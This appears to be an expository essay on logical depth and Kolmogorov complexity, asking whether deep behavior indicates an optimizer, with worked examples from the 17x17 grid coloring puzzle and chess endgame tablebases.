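# Logical depth as evidence that behavior was produced by an optimizer

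## Descriptions, running times and optimizers

The logical depth of an object is the number of steps a computer needs to produce it from its shortest description, or from one nearly as short. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM Research, developed the measure in the 1980s. In *Complexity in the Universe*, he explains that a deep object contains evidence that it came from a long computation, or from a physical process that a computer would take a long time to simulate. His example is a fossil, which is plausible only as a by-product of a long evolution.

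Behavior can be deep in the same sense, and deep behavior might be a sign of an optimizer, a process that searches or selects among alternatives by some criterion. The idea is attractive because organisms, artifacts and solved puzzles all seem to have taken a lot of work to produce. Yet the goal each had to meet (stay alive, cut wood, fit the clues) can be stated in a few words.

Bennett writes about self-organization, the capacity of matter to arrange itself into organized forms under certain conditions. He claims that a deep object has a long computational history but makes no claim about optimizers, so inferring an optimizer from that history requires a separate argument.

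### Behavior as a string of bits

Depth applies to anything that a finite string of 0s and 1s can represent. Bennett lists a genome, a grid of magnetic spins that each point up or down, and a physical state recorded to limited precision. Behavior can be represented this way too. A thermostat that switches a boiler on or off, recorded once a minute, yields a million bits in a little under two years. A chess move takes about twelve bits, six for the square the piece leaves and six for the square it reaches. For a robot arm, someone has to decide how finely to round the joint angles and how often to sample them. Such a choice is a coarse-graining, which describes the system by grouped or averaged states instead of its exact state. A very fine coarse-graining fills the string with tremor and sensor noise, and a very crude one may erase the behavior.

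These choices matter most for short strings. In the discussion printed with Bennett's paper, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann said that anyone who cares about short messages must fix the describing language and the coarse-graining beforehand. Bennett said a message needs a few thousand bits for its depth to be reasonably robust. A chess game of forty moves a side takes under a thousand bits to record, so a single game is too short for its depth to be reasonably robust, however well the winner played.

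### The universal computer and the minimal program

In this theory, a computer reads the description. The standard model is the Turing machine, and *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) sets it out in full. The machine has an endless tape of cells, a head that scans one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. Each rule pairs the machine's current state and the scanned symbol with one operation (write a symbol, or move the head left or right) and a next state. The machine performs one operation per time step and halts when no rule applies. Its running time is the number of operations it performs before halting.

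There are infinitely many Turing machines, each with its own list of rules, but a single universal machine can simulate all the others. It takes an encoded list of rules and some data as input, then applies the rules to the data. Ordinary programming languages have the same power, as does Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. A universal machine can also have a short description. In binary lambda calculus, a language whose programs are strings of bits, an interpreter for the language can be written in the language itself in 232 bits, according to Justine (2022).

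The definitions here assume one fixed universal computer, U. The minimal program of a string x is the shortest program that makes U print exactly x and then halt. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of that program in bits. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this measure independently in the 1960s.

Changing the computer U changes K(x) by at most a constant. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, explain why using Lisp and Java. Putting a Java compiler written in Lisp in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a Lisp program for x. This program is longer than the Java one by the size of the compiler, which is the same for every x. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two complexities never differ by more than a fixed number of bits.

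The constant can be large if the reference computer is contrived. At Bennett's talk, the physicist Andy Albrecht proposed an operating system that prints the human genome whenever the user presses "H", which would seem to make the genome simple. Bennett replied that the operating system ought to count as part of the program, which leaves the genome's complexity unchanged. Treating it as the reference machine instead would shift complexities by at most a large constant, the information in the genome. The reference computer should therefore be a simple one, with no answers built in.

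### Three strings of a million bits

A program that prints a string of a million zeros needs a loop, an instruction to print "0", and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 binary digits to write. The loop and the print instruction stay the same length however long the string is, so nearly all the information is in the count. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* makes the same point about a million 1s, and adds that the number 1,000,000 may itself be compressible. For instance, 10^6 takes fewer characters than the seven digits written out.

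The results of a million fair coin tosses can always be printed by a program that contains the string verbatim and an instruction to print it. Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* gives the overhead in that language as 338 bits, on top of a code for the string that marks its own end. Almost certainly, no program is much shorter. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k bits, and each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2^k has a program that saves more than k bits. For k = 20 that is less than one in a million. In an early paper, Chaitin turned this into a definition of randomness for single sequences. A sequence is patternless if it needs a program about as long as the longest that any sequence of its length needs.

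The first million binary digits of pi look like the coin tosses, but their complexity is close to that of the zeros. Bédard illustrates this with Alice, who wants to send Bob the first ten billion decimal digits. She finds that all ten digits occur about equally often, and a code of 4 bits per digit takes 40 billion bits. Grouping the digits in threes, with a ten-bit code for each of the thousand possible groups, reduces this to about 33 billion, and larger groups save almost nothing more. But if Bob has a computer, she can send one line containing the number of digits she wants and the series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …), which she would never have found from the digits' statistics.

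This also shows why K(x) is hard to find in practice. No algorithm computes it for every string. To be sure that a program is the shortest, one would have to rule out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell whether those still running will ever halt and print x. Finding a short program proves that K(x) is small, but failing to find one does not prove that K(x) is large. Grünwald and Vitányi suggest using an ordinary file compressor such as gzip for a rough estimate, which works for many kinds of data. For the digits of pi, the estimate would be close to a million bits, too high by nearly the whole length of the string. Aaronson, in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that the definition is still useful because it turns loose intuitions, such as "most strings have no pattern", into theorems. Logical depth is also hard to compute for this reason. Wiesner and Ladyman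 (2020), in *Measuring complexity*, class it among measures that their inventors built as thought experiments, and do not regard it as a practical tool.

### Length and running time

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure how long a program runs. The zeros have a short program that finishes about as fast as a computer can print. The coin tosses have only long programs, but the one that contains them verbatim is just as fast. A short program for pi takes longer because it has to calculate the digits.

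The amount of work depends heavily on the program. Alice's series is easy to state but converges slowly. Each further correct bit requires about twice as many terms, so Bob would need something like 2^1,000,000 terms for a million bits and would never finish. A slightly longer program that uses a better series computes them in seconds on an ordinary computer. Because a small difference in length can change the running time this much, logical depth uses the fastest program among those with almost no redundancy, instead of timing only the minimal program.

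Even the better programs for pi take more steps than simply printing the digits, but nobody has shown that they must. Bennett uses the second million digits of pi as an example and says only that the string may be deep. Some equally short program might produce it much faster. He also gives strings that provably have no such shortcut, but the program that defines them, though only a few lines long, would need more time and memory than any physical machine could provide.

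*What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* (Bennett, 2012) connects the running time of a short program to the origin of an object x through an analogy between programs and scientific explanations. Every program that prints x is a candidate explanation of x. A program with padding, or with details that a shorter program could have derived, is like an explanation with unnecessary assumptions. If the minimal program is the most plausible explanation, its running time is the number of steps in the most plausible history of x. Someone who doubts that brevity is a guide to how things came about has no reason to infer an object's history from a running time.

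A program for pi is a few lines of text that somebody could type in a minute. Running it starts a long computation, but only the output can be evidence that the computation was done, since the program's text would be the same if nobody had ever run it. Bennett calls such inputs "ambitious" and notes that they can be shallow, or even random. The same caution applies to behavior, because a system's rules may be short and quick to write down while the behavior that follows from them takes very long to compute.

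### What counts as an optimizer

Under the working definition, an optimizer is a process that searches or selects among alternatives by a criterion, so that its result scores high on that criterion. It doesn't need a mind or foresight. A program that shuffles exam timetables and keeps the ones with fewer clashes is an optimizer, and so is natural selection, which keeps the variants that leave more descendants.

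The definition excludes a boulder that rolls to the bottom of a valley. One can describe the boulder as seeking low ground, but nothing compares one resting place with another. A looser definition that included the boulder would be useful for some purposes, but it would make the inference from depth to an optimizer nearly uninformative, because most physical processes settle toward something and would qualify as optimizers whether or not their results were deep.

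It must also be possible to state the criterion without reciting the result. Otherwise, any process would score perfectly on the criterion "produce exactly what this process produced". For an exam timetable, "no student sits two exams at once" is an acceptable criterion, but a printout of the finished timetable is not.

In the timetable case, the process is the shuffling and keeping, which may go through millions of candidates. The criterion fits on one line, and the result is a table of rooms and hours. Properties of one are easily mistaken for properties of another. A short criterion does not guarantee a result with a short description, because many timetables may satisfy it equally well and chance may decide among them. Wiesner and Ladyman similarly distinguish the order of a complex system from the order it produces. A beehive has a division of labor and produces honeycomb. Their other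 example is the weather, which produces snowflakes. Honeycomb and snowflakes are both intricate and six-sided, but only the bees were shaped by selection, and an observer could not infer this from the hexagons alone.

Depth is a property of the result, so it can be used even when the process that produced the result is long gone. Bennett wanted a measure of structure and deliberately excluded function, because a dead body, a book or a fossil does nothing and is still plainly complex. Depth therefore takes no account of how well the result serves any purpose, and the definitions do not link a high score on a criterion to a long computational history.

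Some descriptions of logical depth make it sound like selection. In *Measuring Complexity*, Szabo (1994) describes it as the computation needed to produce a bit pattern, "to discriminate it from other possible bit patterns", and contrasts the DNA of a condor with a hot gas, whose formation doesn't discriminate among configurations. But a program that computes pi works out one digit after another without comparing its output with alternatives. It singles out one of 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit strings without any criterion for which string is better.

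### Three versions of the claim

"Depth indicates an optimizer" can mean at least three things.

- Necessity: every optimizer's behavior is deep.
- Sufficiency: everything deep came from an optimizer.
- Evidence: learning that something is deep raises the probability that an optimizer produced it.

Necessity and sufficiency are universal claims, so one clear counterexample refutes either. An optimizer with shallow behavior refutes only necessity, and a deep object produced without any optimizer refutes only sufficiency.

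The evidence claim is harder to refute, because it concerns rates. By Bayes' rule, depth raises the probability of an optimizer exactly when deep results are more common among the products of optimizers than among the products of everything else:

P(deep | optimizer) > P(deep | no optimizer)

Depth can be evidence of an optimizer even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for one. But it may do little to show that one was involved if optimizers produce deep behavior at nearly the same rate as everything else, or if optimizers are rare to begin with. The rates depend on what "everything else" includes. Depth may look like a strong sign of an optimizer when the alternatives are tossed coins and hot gases, but a much weaker one when they include processes that compute for a very long time with no criterion.

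## What logical depth measures

Comparing how often optimizers and other processes produce deep results requires an exact definition of depth. Bennett's definition grew out of Kolmogorov's 1965 remark that an object can have a very short program and yet take an unrealistically long computation to reconstruct from it. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) reports that Kolmogorov promised to study the matter but published no further papers on time limits. Bennett's idea first appeared in print in 1977, when Chaitin quoted his description of a deep structure as "superficially random but subtly redundant".

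Two years later the computer scientist Leonard Adleman gave a numerical example. The number 2^136 + 1 has 41 digits, which are easy to compute from its short description. A random number of that size has no short description. "The largest prime factor of 2^136 + 1" is also a short description, but computing the digits of that factor takes far more effort. How much more depends on the method. A laptop can now factor a 41-digit number in moments, so an object that appears to need a lot of work may need much less with a better algorithm.

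### From the minimal program to a stable definition

Bennett's first attempt at a definition, in a 1988 paper that Semenov and colleagues quote, equates a string's depth with the running time of its minimal program. That definition is unstable because changing one bit of a string can greatly change its depth. Suppose the minimal program for a string x is 100,000 bits long and runs for a trillion steps, while a print program, which contains x verbatim, is 100,010 bits long and finishes in a few hundred thousand steps. The depth of x is then a trillion. Flipping one bit of x adds about 17 bits to the slow program, which must now specify which bit to flip, but leaves the print program's length unchanged. The print program becomes the shorter of the two, and the depth falls to a few hundred thousand. Switching to another universal computer can cause the same jump, because it may lengthen the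 two programs by different amounts.

His second attempt uses the fastest program that is no more than s bits longer than the minimal one, where s is a chosen number called the significance. With s = 20, x is shallow both before and after the bit is flipped, because the print program qualifies in both cases. A string whose slow program is 50,000 bits shorter than any fast one would stay deep after the same flip.

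This version treats every program much longer than the minimal one as a bad explanation of x, but some are good explanations. For example, a procedure might use 1,000 coin tosses and produce the same x for nearly every sequence of tosses. A program for it has to include one particular sequence, which might make it 1,000 bits longer than the minimal program, too long to qualify when s = 20. Yet there are nearly 2^1,000 such programs, one for each sequence that works. Typing programs at random would produce any particular one 2^1,000 times less often than the minimal program, but would produce some member of the group about as often as the minimal program.

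Bennett's preferred definition takes care of this case. As he puts it in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself*, an object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes it in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits. The depth at significance s is therefore the least running time of any program compressible by less than s bits. With |p| for the length of a program p in bits, the two rules for which programs qualify are:

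- second attempt: |p| ≤ K(x) + s
- preferred definition: |p| < K(p) + s

The second attempt compares a program's length with that of the shortest program for x, while the preferred definition compares it with the length of the shortest description of the program itself. The coin-tossing program qualifies under the preferred definition because its tosses have no shorter description. A print program for a highly regular string still fails because the copy of the string inside it can be compressed. Programs that met the old condition also meet the new one, up to a constant, so the change can lower a string's depth but cannot raise it by much.

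Each bit of significance corresponds to one bit of ad hoc assumption. If x is d-deep with 100 bits of significance, anyone who proposes that x arose in fewer than d steps must assume at least 100 bits of detail that a simpler account would supply.

### Depth as a curve

A string has a depth for each significance level s, so its depth is a curve. The curve never rises, because a larger s lets more programs qualify. For a string of n bits, it levels out at about s = n − K(x), where the print program qualifies. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013) note in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* that the depth from there on is at most of order n log n steps. The quantity n − K(x) is the string's redundancy, the number of bits a perfect compressor would save. A string therefore cannot be deeper than its printing time at a significance level above its redundancy.

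The curve can also drop suddenly. *On the rate of decrease in logical depth* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2017) proves that adding a single bit of significance can cut the depth of some n-bit strings by an amount that grows faster than any computable function of n. The proof starts from strings whose shortest programs run longer than any computable limit. Such strings must exist, because otherwise one could compute K(x) by running every candidate program up to the limit and choosing the shortest that prints x. The same strings have modest depth once s is large enough for the print program to qualify. Since s reaches that value in at most about n one-bit steps, depth must fall by an incomputably large amount in at least one of them.

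A depth reported at a single value of s can mislead if the depth drops at a slightly larger s. Changing the reference computer shifts program lengths by a constant, which might be enough to give the string the lower depth. A claim of depth is much safer if it still holds when s is several hundred bits larger.

### Rejecting a fast origin

Bennett also states the definition in terms of probability. He imagines a monkey typing programs for U on a keyboard with two keys, 0 and 1. The monkey types a particular program p with probability 2^−|p|, a factor of one half for each bit. Programs mark their own ends, so U knows when to stop reading and no program is the beginning of another. The algorithmic probability of x is the chance that the monkey's program prints x and halts:

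P(x) = the sum of 2^−|p| over all programs p that print x and halt

Short programs dominate this sum. Leonid Levin proved that −log₂ P(x) equals K(x) to within a constant, so including the longer programs barely changes the complexity of x. They matter for depth, because the fast programs are often among them. Let P_t(x) be the same sum over only those programs that halt within t steps. Then x is t-deep with b bits of confidence if

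P_t(x) / P(x) < 2^−b

In the example of the trillion-step program, suppose only the minimal program and the print program matter. The minimal program contributes 2^−100,000 and the print program contributes 2^−100,010. For any t between their running times, the ratio is just under 2^−10, or about one in a thousand. If the print program were fifty bits longer than the minimal program instead of ten, the ratio would be less than one in a quadrillion.

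Bennett reads the ratio as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that a process of no more than t steps produced x, and b bits of confidence allow one to reject it as less likely than b tails in a row from a fair coin. Strictly, the ratio is the conditional probability that the computation took no more than t steps, given that the monkey has produced x. An ordinary significance level is instead the probability of such data if the null hypothesis is true.

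Bennett assumes that the programs for x, weighted by how likely the monkey is to type them, fairly represent all the causal or logical processes that could have produced x. Anyone who thinks certain quick processes are far more common in nature than the length of their programs suggests should trust the figure less. Rejecting a fast origin also doesn't establish whether the slow one involved a goal.

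Logical depth measures steps of computation, so an object's age doesn't determine its depth. Bennett gives the example of an old rock whose long history was, as he says, "rather uneventful". Its isotopes may record the time since it solidified, but the rock is shallow if a computer could simulate its aging quickly.

The probabilistic definition agrees closely with the one based on compressible programs. Antunes and colleagues give a short proof that depth under one definition implies depth under the other, with b changing by at most a constant plus K(b). Since b can be described in roughly log b bits, this change is small.

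Nobody knows whether the second attempt also agrees. In their earlier paper, Antunes and colleagues call a closely related question a major open problem. It has not been proved that if fast programs together give x a high probability, some single program for x is both short and fast. Bennett allows that some objects may be "deterministically deep but probabilistically shallow", meaning that a great many long programs produce them quickly but no short program does. A randomized search that nearly always ends at the same answer might produce such an object.

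### Zeros, coin tosses and the digits of pi

A string of zeros has a high algorithmic probability, much of which comes from a short program that prints zeros in a fast loop. The ratio P_t(x)/P(x) is therefore sizable even when t is barely long enough to print the string, so it gives no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis that the string was produced quickly.

Coin tosses are shallow for a different reason. A typical string of n tosses has a tiny algorithmic probability, not far from 2^−n. But a significant fraction of that probability comes from a fast program that contains the string and prints it, because no slower program can be much shorter.

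In the abstract of his 1988 paper, which Semenov and colleagues quote, Bennett lists the digits of pi and the human body among things that contain internal evidence of a nontrivial causal history. In his later talk, he leaves open whether the digits of pi are deep. An objector could call them shallow, since good algorithms compute n digits in roughly n steps multiplied by a few powers of log n.

Much of this disagreement is about the time scale. For a million bits, log n is about 20, so calculating pi may take hundreds or thousands of times as many steps as printing a million zeros. If "deep" means taking noticeably longer than printing, the digits of pi could well be deep. But running times also depend on the reference computer. Bennett gives the example of a machine that needs t² + 4t + 23 steps to simulate t steps of another. It would turn a million steps into just over a trillion, a far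 larger change than a few thousandfold. Pi is shallow on a scale that contrasts polynomial with exponential times, which is coarse enough to hold across reference computers. A claim that a robot's behavior is deep therefore needs a time scale too.

### A provably deep string

Bennett constructs strings that are certain to be deep, even on a very coarse scale. For example, a program can add up the probability that each 10,000-bit string receives from all computations that run for fewer than 2^10,000 steps, a number with 3,011 digits. It then prints the first string, in numerical order, whose total is below 2^−5,000.

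Such a string must exist. The probabilities of all outputs sum to less than 1, because some of the monkey's programs never halt, so fewer than 2^5,000 strings can have a total probability of 2^−5,000 or more. The rest of the 2^10,000 strings of this length fall below the threshold, and one of them comes first.

It is deep because the procedure that finds it has a short description. Let c be the number of bits needed to program the procedure. The number 10,000 takes another 14, so the monkey types the whole program with probability 2^−(c + 14), and P(x) is at least that large. If c is 1,000, the ratio of fast probability to total probability is below

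2^−5,000 / 2^−1,014 = 2^−3,986

The string is therefore 2^10,000-deep with about 3,986 bits of confidence. For general N the confidence is about N/2 − log N − c bits.

One can also work out the first half of the string. Exactly 2^5,000 strings begin with 5,000 zeros. If each of them reached the threshold, their probabilities would add up to at least 1, which is impossible, so at least one falls short. These strings come first in numerical order, so the string the procedure prints must begin with 5,000 zeros. The other 5,000 bits would look like coin tosses to anyone limited to fewer than 2^10,000 steps, so a deep string need not look organized.

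The procedure needs memory exponential in N and running time doubly exponential in N, so no one will ever run it. Its proof that deep strings exist does not depend on any unproven conjecture, but it is not evidence that nature or engineering produces them.

Semenov and colleagues describe a similar construction that works for any computable time limit. It picks the first n-bit string that no program shorter than n bits prints within the limit. A program that contains n can find this string by running every program shorter than n bits up to the limit, so the string's complexity is only of order log n. Since this works for every computable limit, no computable function of a string's length gives an upper bound on its depth.

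### The slow growth law

A fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. Bennett calls this property the slow growth law and regards it as essential to any measure of organized complexity.

The deterministic half follows from joining two programs. Suppose a fast program p with little redundancy produces x, and a short program q quickly turns x into y. Running p and then q produces y quickly. The joint program is more compressible than p by at most the length of q, plus a constant. So if x is shallow, y is shallow too, at a slightly higher significance. q must be short because a long program could contain a deep string and copy it to the output.

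The random half starts with the case of the monkey and no input. Every string x that is t-deep with b bits of confidence satisfies P_t(x) < 2^−b · P(x). Since the P(x) sum to less than 1 over all strings, adding up this inequality over the deep strings shows that the chance of the monkey's program printing any of them within t steps is below 2^−b. For b = 20, that is less than one in a million.

The general law holds only with some slack. Bennett puts the slack in running time at a polynomial, and the slack in confidence at a constant plus a term of order log b, where b is the number of bits of confidence. When b is 1,000, log b is about 10, so the constant is usually the larger loss. Because of the polynomial, the law cannot rule out a modest gain in depth, such as from a million steps to a few million.

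Bennett illustrates the slow growth law with a flask of sterile nutrient solution. The second law of thermodynamics allows the nutrients to turn into bacteria, since free energy would fall, but the slow growth law makes it extremely unlikely that they do so quickly. If someone adds a single bacterium, bacteria soon fill the flask. This is consistent with the slow growth law because the full flask is only slightly deeper than the bacterium that went in.

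For the same reason, depth is fairly insensitive to how someone records an object. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* lists several changes that have little effect on depth, including copying a string many times and padding it with zeros or random digits. Passing the string through a noisy channel also changes its depth little but lowers the significance. A recording of behavior with some sensor noise can therefore still be deep, though the evidence is weaker.

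### Shallow apart, deep together

The law applies to everything that goes into a process at once, and two shallow inputs can be deep in combination. Bennett's example uses the operation XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. Take a deep string x and a string r of coin tosses of the same length, and let y be the XOR of the two. With only eight bits, to show the arithmetic:

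- x = 01101001
- r = 11000101
- y = 10101100

At full length, r is shallow because it is random. y is shallow too, because flipping the bits of x according to fair coin tosses makes every outcome equally likely. Together, however, r and y are deep. Their XOR is the deep string x, and computing it takes hardly longer than reading the two strings. If the pair were shallow, this fast computation would turn a shallow input into a deep output, which the slow growth law rules out.

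The string y is deep relative to r, meaning that every near-minimal program that computes y from r runs for a long time. A program that contains y verbatim could print it quickly, but would be far longer than one that computes x from its short description and combines x with r.

Two objects can be correlated without being deep together. When a hammer shatters a pane of glass, the broken faces of neighboring pieces match in great detail. Bennett counts this as a large amount of shared information with a short history, because one blow produced all of it.

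The example implies that the depth of a system's behavior can depend on what is recorded. Its outputs might be indistinguishable from coin tosses on their own but deep when paired with its inputs.

### Work stored in an object

An ephemeris is a table of the daily positions of the moon and planets over many years. It contains no more information than the equations of motion and starting positions used to calculate it, but people bought such tables because they saved the work of calculation. Logical depth measures this kind of value, the work that the receiver of a message would otherwise have to repeat. Juedes, Lathrop and Lutz, in *Computational Depth and Reducibility*, describe depth as computational work added to the information in an object and stored in the object's organization. An actual ephemeris may be only mildly deep, since a modern computer can produce one quickly.

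Their main example is an infinite sequence that answers the halting problem. Its nth bit is 1 if the nth Turing machine halts when given n as input, and 0 if it runs forever. The first million bits contain only about 20 bits of information, because they can be computed from the number of the first million machines that halt. One runs all the machines side by side until that many have stopped, and the rest will never halt. This takes an immense amount of time, but someone who has the sequence can use it to compute any computable sequence in polynomial time. A random sequence contains vastly more information but is much less useful, because it helps only with problems that a computer generating its own random bits could already solve efficiently.

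Bennett proved that the halting sequence is deep, in a version of the definition for infinite sequences. Juedes and colleagues extended the result to every sequence that can be used to compute a non-negligible share of the computable sequences reasonably quickly. The theorem doesn't imply the converse, so a deep sequence may be of no use to anyone.

Chaitin's number Omega is the probability that the monkey's program halts. Its binary digits encode the same answers as the halting sequence above in exponentially fewer bits. The sequence gives those answers directly, but extracting them from Omega takes so long that *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* classes Omega as shallow, and indeed random.

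Bennett's "ambitious" objects, the inputs that start a long computation which eventually halts, are shallow, like Omega. A minimal program, for example, is nearly incompressible, because if it were much longer than its own shortest description, a still shorter program would produce the same output. Nearly incompressible strings are shallow, so a minimal program is shallow even when its output is the provably deep string of 10,000 bits.

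Depth also differs from the difficulty of finding an object's short description. Bennett calls an object cryptic if finding a near-minimal program for it, given the object, takes a long computation. Suppose a cipher expands a 256-bit secret key into a million bits of output within a second. The output is shallow, because the cipher and the key together form a short, fast program for it. If the cipher is good, the output is also cryptic, because nobody who sees it can recover the key in a reasonable time. The existence of such objects depends on the unproven assumption that some functions are easy to compute and hard to invert.

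A deep object can also be cryptic, in which case an observer is likely to mistake it for noise. The effort of decoding a recording does not measure the effort that went into producing it.

### The minimum useful length

Short strings have little room for significance. Bennett set the minimum length at a few thousand bits because a string should be longer than both the program that lets one simple computer simulate another and the simple algorithms in the proof of the slow growth law. Each of these adds a fixed number of bits to the programs being compared.

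For the provably deep string, for example, the confidence is about N/2 − log N − c bits, where N is the string's length. If c is 1,000, a string of 2,000 bits gives no confidence. The confidence becomes positive just above that length and reaches 1,000 bits at a little over 4,000. A more compact programming language would lower c, so the minimum length of a few thousand bits is a rule of thumb.

For a recording of behavior to be deep with 1,000 bits of significance, it must be at least 1,000 bits longer than its minimal program, plus enough to cover the overheads. Significance comes from redundancy, not length alone, so ten million bits of sensor noise would not qualify.

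## Whether optimizers produce deep behavior

"The best option by this criterion" is a short description whenever the criterion is short, but finding that option can take a very long time. Optimizers therefore look like a natural source of depth. Szabo argues that tools and organisms become logically deep when a great deal of evolution, design or computation goes into making them both functional and simple. He adds that depth measures how much work went into producing an object, which can differ from the object's value.

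*How Deep is Your Coloring?* (2012), a blog post on computational complexity, gives an abstract example. A program A accepts any string of n bits, and the goal is to find the string on which A runs longest, with ties going to the first in numerical order. Describing this string takes a fixed number of bits for A and about log n bits for n. Finding it seems to require running A on all 2^n inputs, which for n = 100 means about 10^30 runs. Nobody can prove in general that no faster method exists, because the proof would have to settle open problems in complexity theory.

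### The 17×17 grid

The post's main example is a coloring puzzle. Each cell of a 17×17 grid gets one of four colors, and no rectangle with sides parallel to the edges may have four corners of the same color. Each of the 136 pairs of rows forms a rectangle with each of the 136 pairs of columns, so there are 136² = 18,496 rectangles to check. At two bits per cell, a coloring takes 578 bits, so there are 2^578 colorings, or about 10^174.

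Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, set the puzzle in November 2009 on the blog Computational Complexity. He offered a prize of $289, which *An NP-Complete Problem in Grid Coloring* (2012) gives as 17². One reader's program tried more than 131 million grids by making random changes and found no solution. Serious researchers failed too, and Gasarch began to think that no solution existed, according to the blog's post *The 17x17 problem SOLVED! (also 18x18)* (2012). That post announced the winners, Bernd Steinbach and Christian Posthoff, who had colored an 18×18 grid and deleted one row and one column to get a 17×17 grid.

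### Naming one coloring

More than one coloring obeys the rule about rectangles, so *How Deep is Your Coloring?* uses the lexicographically first one. Each coloring can be written row by row as a 578-bit number, and the first solution is the one with the smallest number. A short program can find it by counting up from zero, checking the 18,496 rectangles for each number, and printing the first number that passes.

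The post calls the resulting string apparently deep, assuming one can specify the problem in under about 500 bits. If the specification took the full 500 bits, the string would have only 78 bits of redundancy and so at most about 78 bits of significance. The grid is also too small for a robust claim, since it has 578 bits and Bennett recommends a few thousand.

An optimizer that stops at the first acceptable coloring it meets will almost certainly return some other string. The 18×18 coloring that Steinbach and Posthoff published starts with color 2, for example, so swapping colors 1 and 2 gives an equally valid coloring that comes earlier. Swapping rows, swapping columns and reflecting the grid along a diagonal also turn one solution into another. Describing a particular solution therefore takes extra bits to specify these choices:

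- the order of the rows: log₂ 17! ≈ 48.3 bits
- the order of the columns: another 48.3 bits
- the naming of the colors: log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits
- whether to reflect: 1 bit

The total is about 102 bits. Adding a 500-bit specification gives a 602-bit description, which is longer than the coloring itself. If no shorter specification existed, a typical rearranged solution would be shallow, because a program that simply contained it would be about as short as one that searched for it. A more compact programming language might reduce the specification to 300 bits, leaving about 176 bits of redundancy.

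The same problem affects any optimizer whose criterion ranks many results equally. The arbitrary choice among them adds bits to the description without adding computation. The effect is weaker for larger grids, because the number of bits needed to specify the order of the rows and columns grows more slowly than the number of cells.

### How the solvers shortened the search

Nobody found a coloring by going through the 10^174 possibilities. *Artificial Intelligence and Creativity* reports that Steinbach and Posthoff began with SAT solvers, programs that look for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions. The fastest of the four they tried colored a 14×14 grid in about half a second and a 15×15 grid in 46 minutes. None could color a larger grid directly. They also tried placing one color at a time. They fitted the first color into 81 of the 324 cells of the 18×18 grid, but could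 not then fit the second.

They succeeded by assuming the coloring had a rotational symmetry. Quarter turns divide the grid's 324 cells into 81 groups of four, and each group had to contain all four colors. Once the solver had placed one color, rotating its pattern by 90, 180 and 270 degrees gave the other three. The solver found such a coloring in about 59 hours. A better encoding, with 162 true-or-false variables instead of 324, cut the time to about 27 hours.

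The symmetry also shortens the description of the finished coloring to 162 bits, two for each of the 81 groups. A program can store these bits, apply the rotations and print the coloring almost immediately. The coloring therefore cannot be deep with more than about 162 bits of significance, and a program that searched for it would need many of those bits for its own instructions. So the coloring has little or no depth, even though it took 59 hours to compute.

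Eight years later, Liu, Chew and Heule found an 18×18 coloring in under a second (*Avoiding Monochromatic Rectangles Using Shift Patterns*, 2020). They had noticed that within certain square blocks of smaller grids, each row was a copy of the row above, shifted by one cell. For the 18×18 grid, they imposed this pattern on 3×3 blocks, and then again on 9×9 blocks made of the smaller ones. That left 36 cells to choose freely, so 72 bits and the shifting rule describe the whole coloring. The solution is new, since no rearrangement of rows, columns and colors turns it into Steinbach and Posthoff's.

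The time spent discovering the pattern doesn't count toward depth, because a program can simply include the pattern, which takes only a sentence or two to state. So the effort people put into a problem is a poor guide to the depth of its solution. *Rectangle Free Coloring of Grids* (Fenner, Gasarch and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar case with a 21×12 grid, which Steinbach and Posthoff had found even harder than the 18×18 one. Tom Sirgedas then guessed that the solution would have a pattern in its 3×3 blocks, and his program found a coloring in a few minutes. Fenner and colleagues color a 20×16 grid without any search, using a formula based on finite fields (number systems with finitely many elements).

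None of these methods finds the lexicographically first 17×17 coloring, which could still be deep. One could build it cell by cell, giving each cell the lowest-numbered color that still lets the partial coloring extend to a full one. This takes at most three checks per cell, or 867 for the whole grid. However, Computational Complexity's *17x17* (2012) reports that deciding whether a partial coloring extends to a full one is NP-complete. A fast general method would also quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The theorem is about grids and partial colorings in general, though, so this particular grid might have a shortcut. In a comment on *How Deep is Your Coloring?*, Gasarch asked whether anyone had ever proved a natural string to be deep.

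### Perfect play in chess endgames

The coloring is a single result. A policy, the full table or function that says what a system does in each situation, can be far longer. Chess programmers have computed perfect policies for positions with few pieces, using a method that works backward from the end of the game:

1. List every arrangement of the pieces, with either side to move, and mark each checkmate as lost for the side to move.
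2. Mark a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the programmers compute the tables with fewer pieces first. If they record the round in which they mark each position, they also get the number of moves to checkmate.

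The rules of chess and this procedure fit into a small program, but the tables it produces are enormous. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) puts the tables for all five-piece endings at 7.05 gigabytes and those for six pieces at 1.2 terabytes. According to *Pentago is a First Player Win* (2014), the seven-piece tables take up 140 terabytes, and a supercomputer at Moscow State University needed six months to compute them. If the program were 100 kilobytes long, the seven-piece tables would be more than a billion times longer. The tables are therefore highly redundant, unlike the grid coloring.

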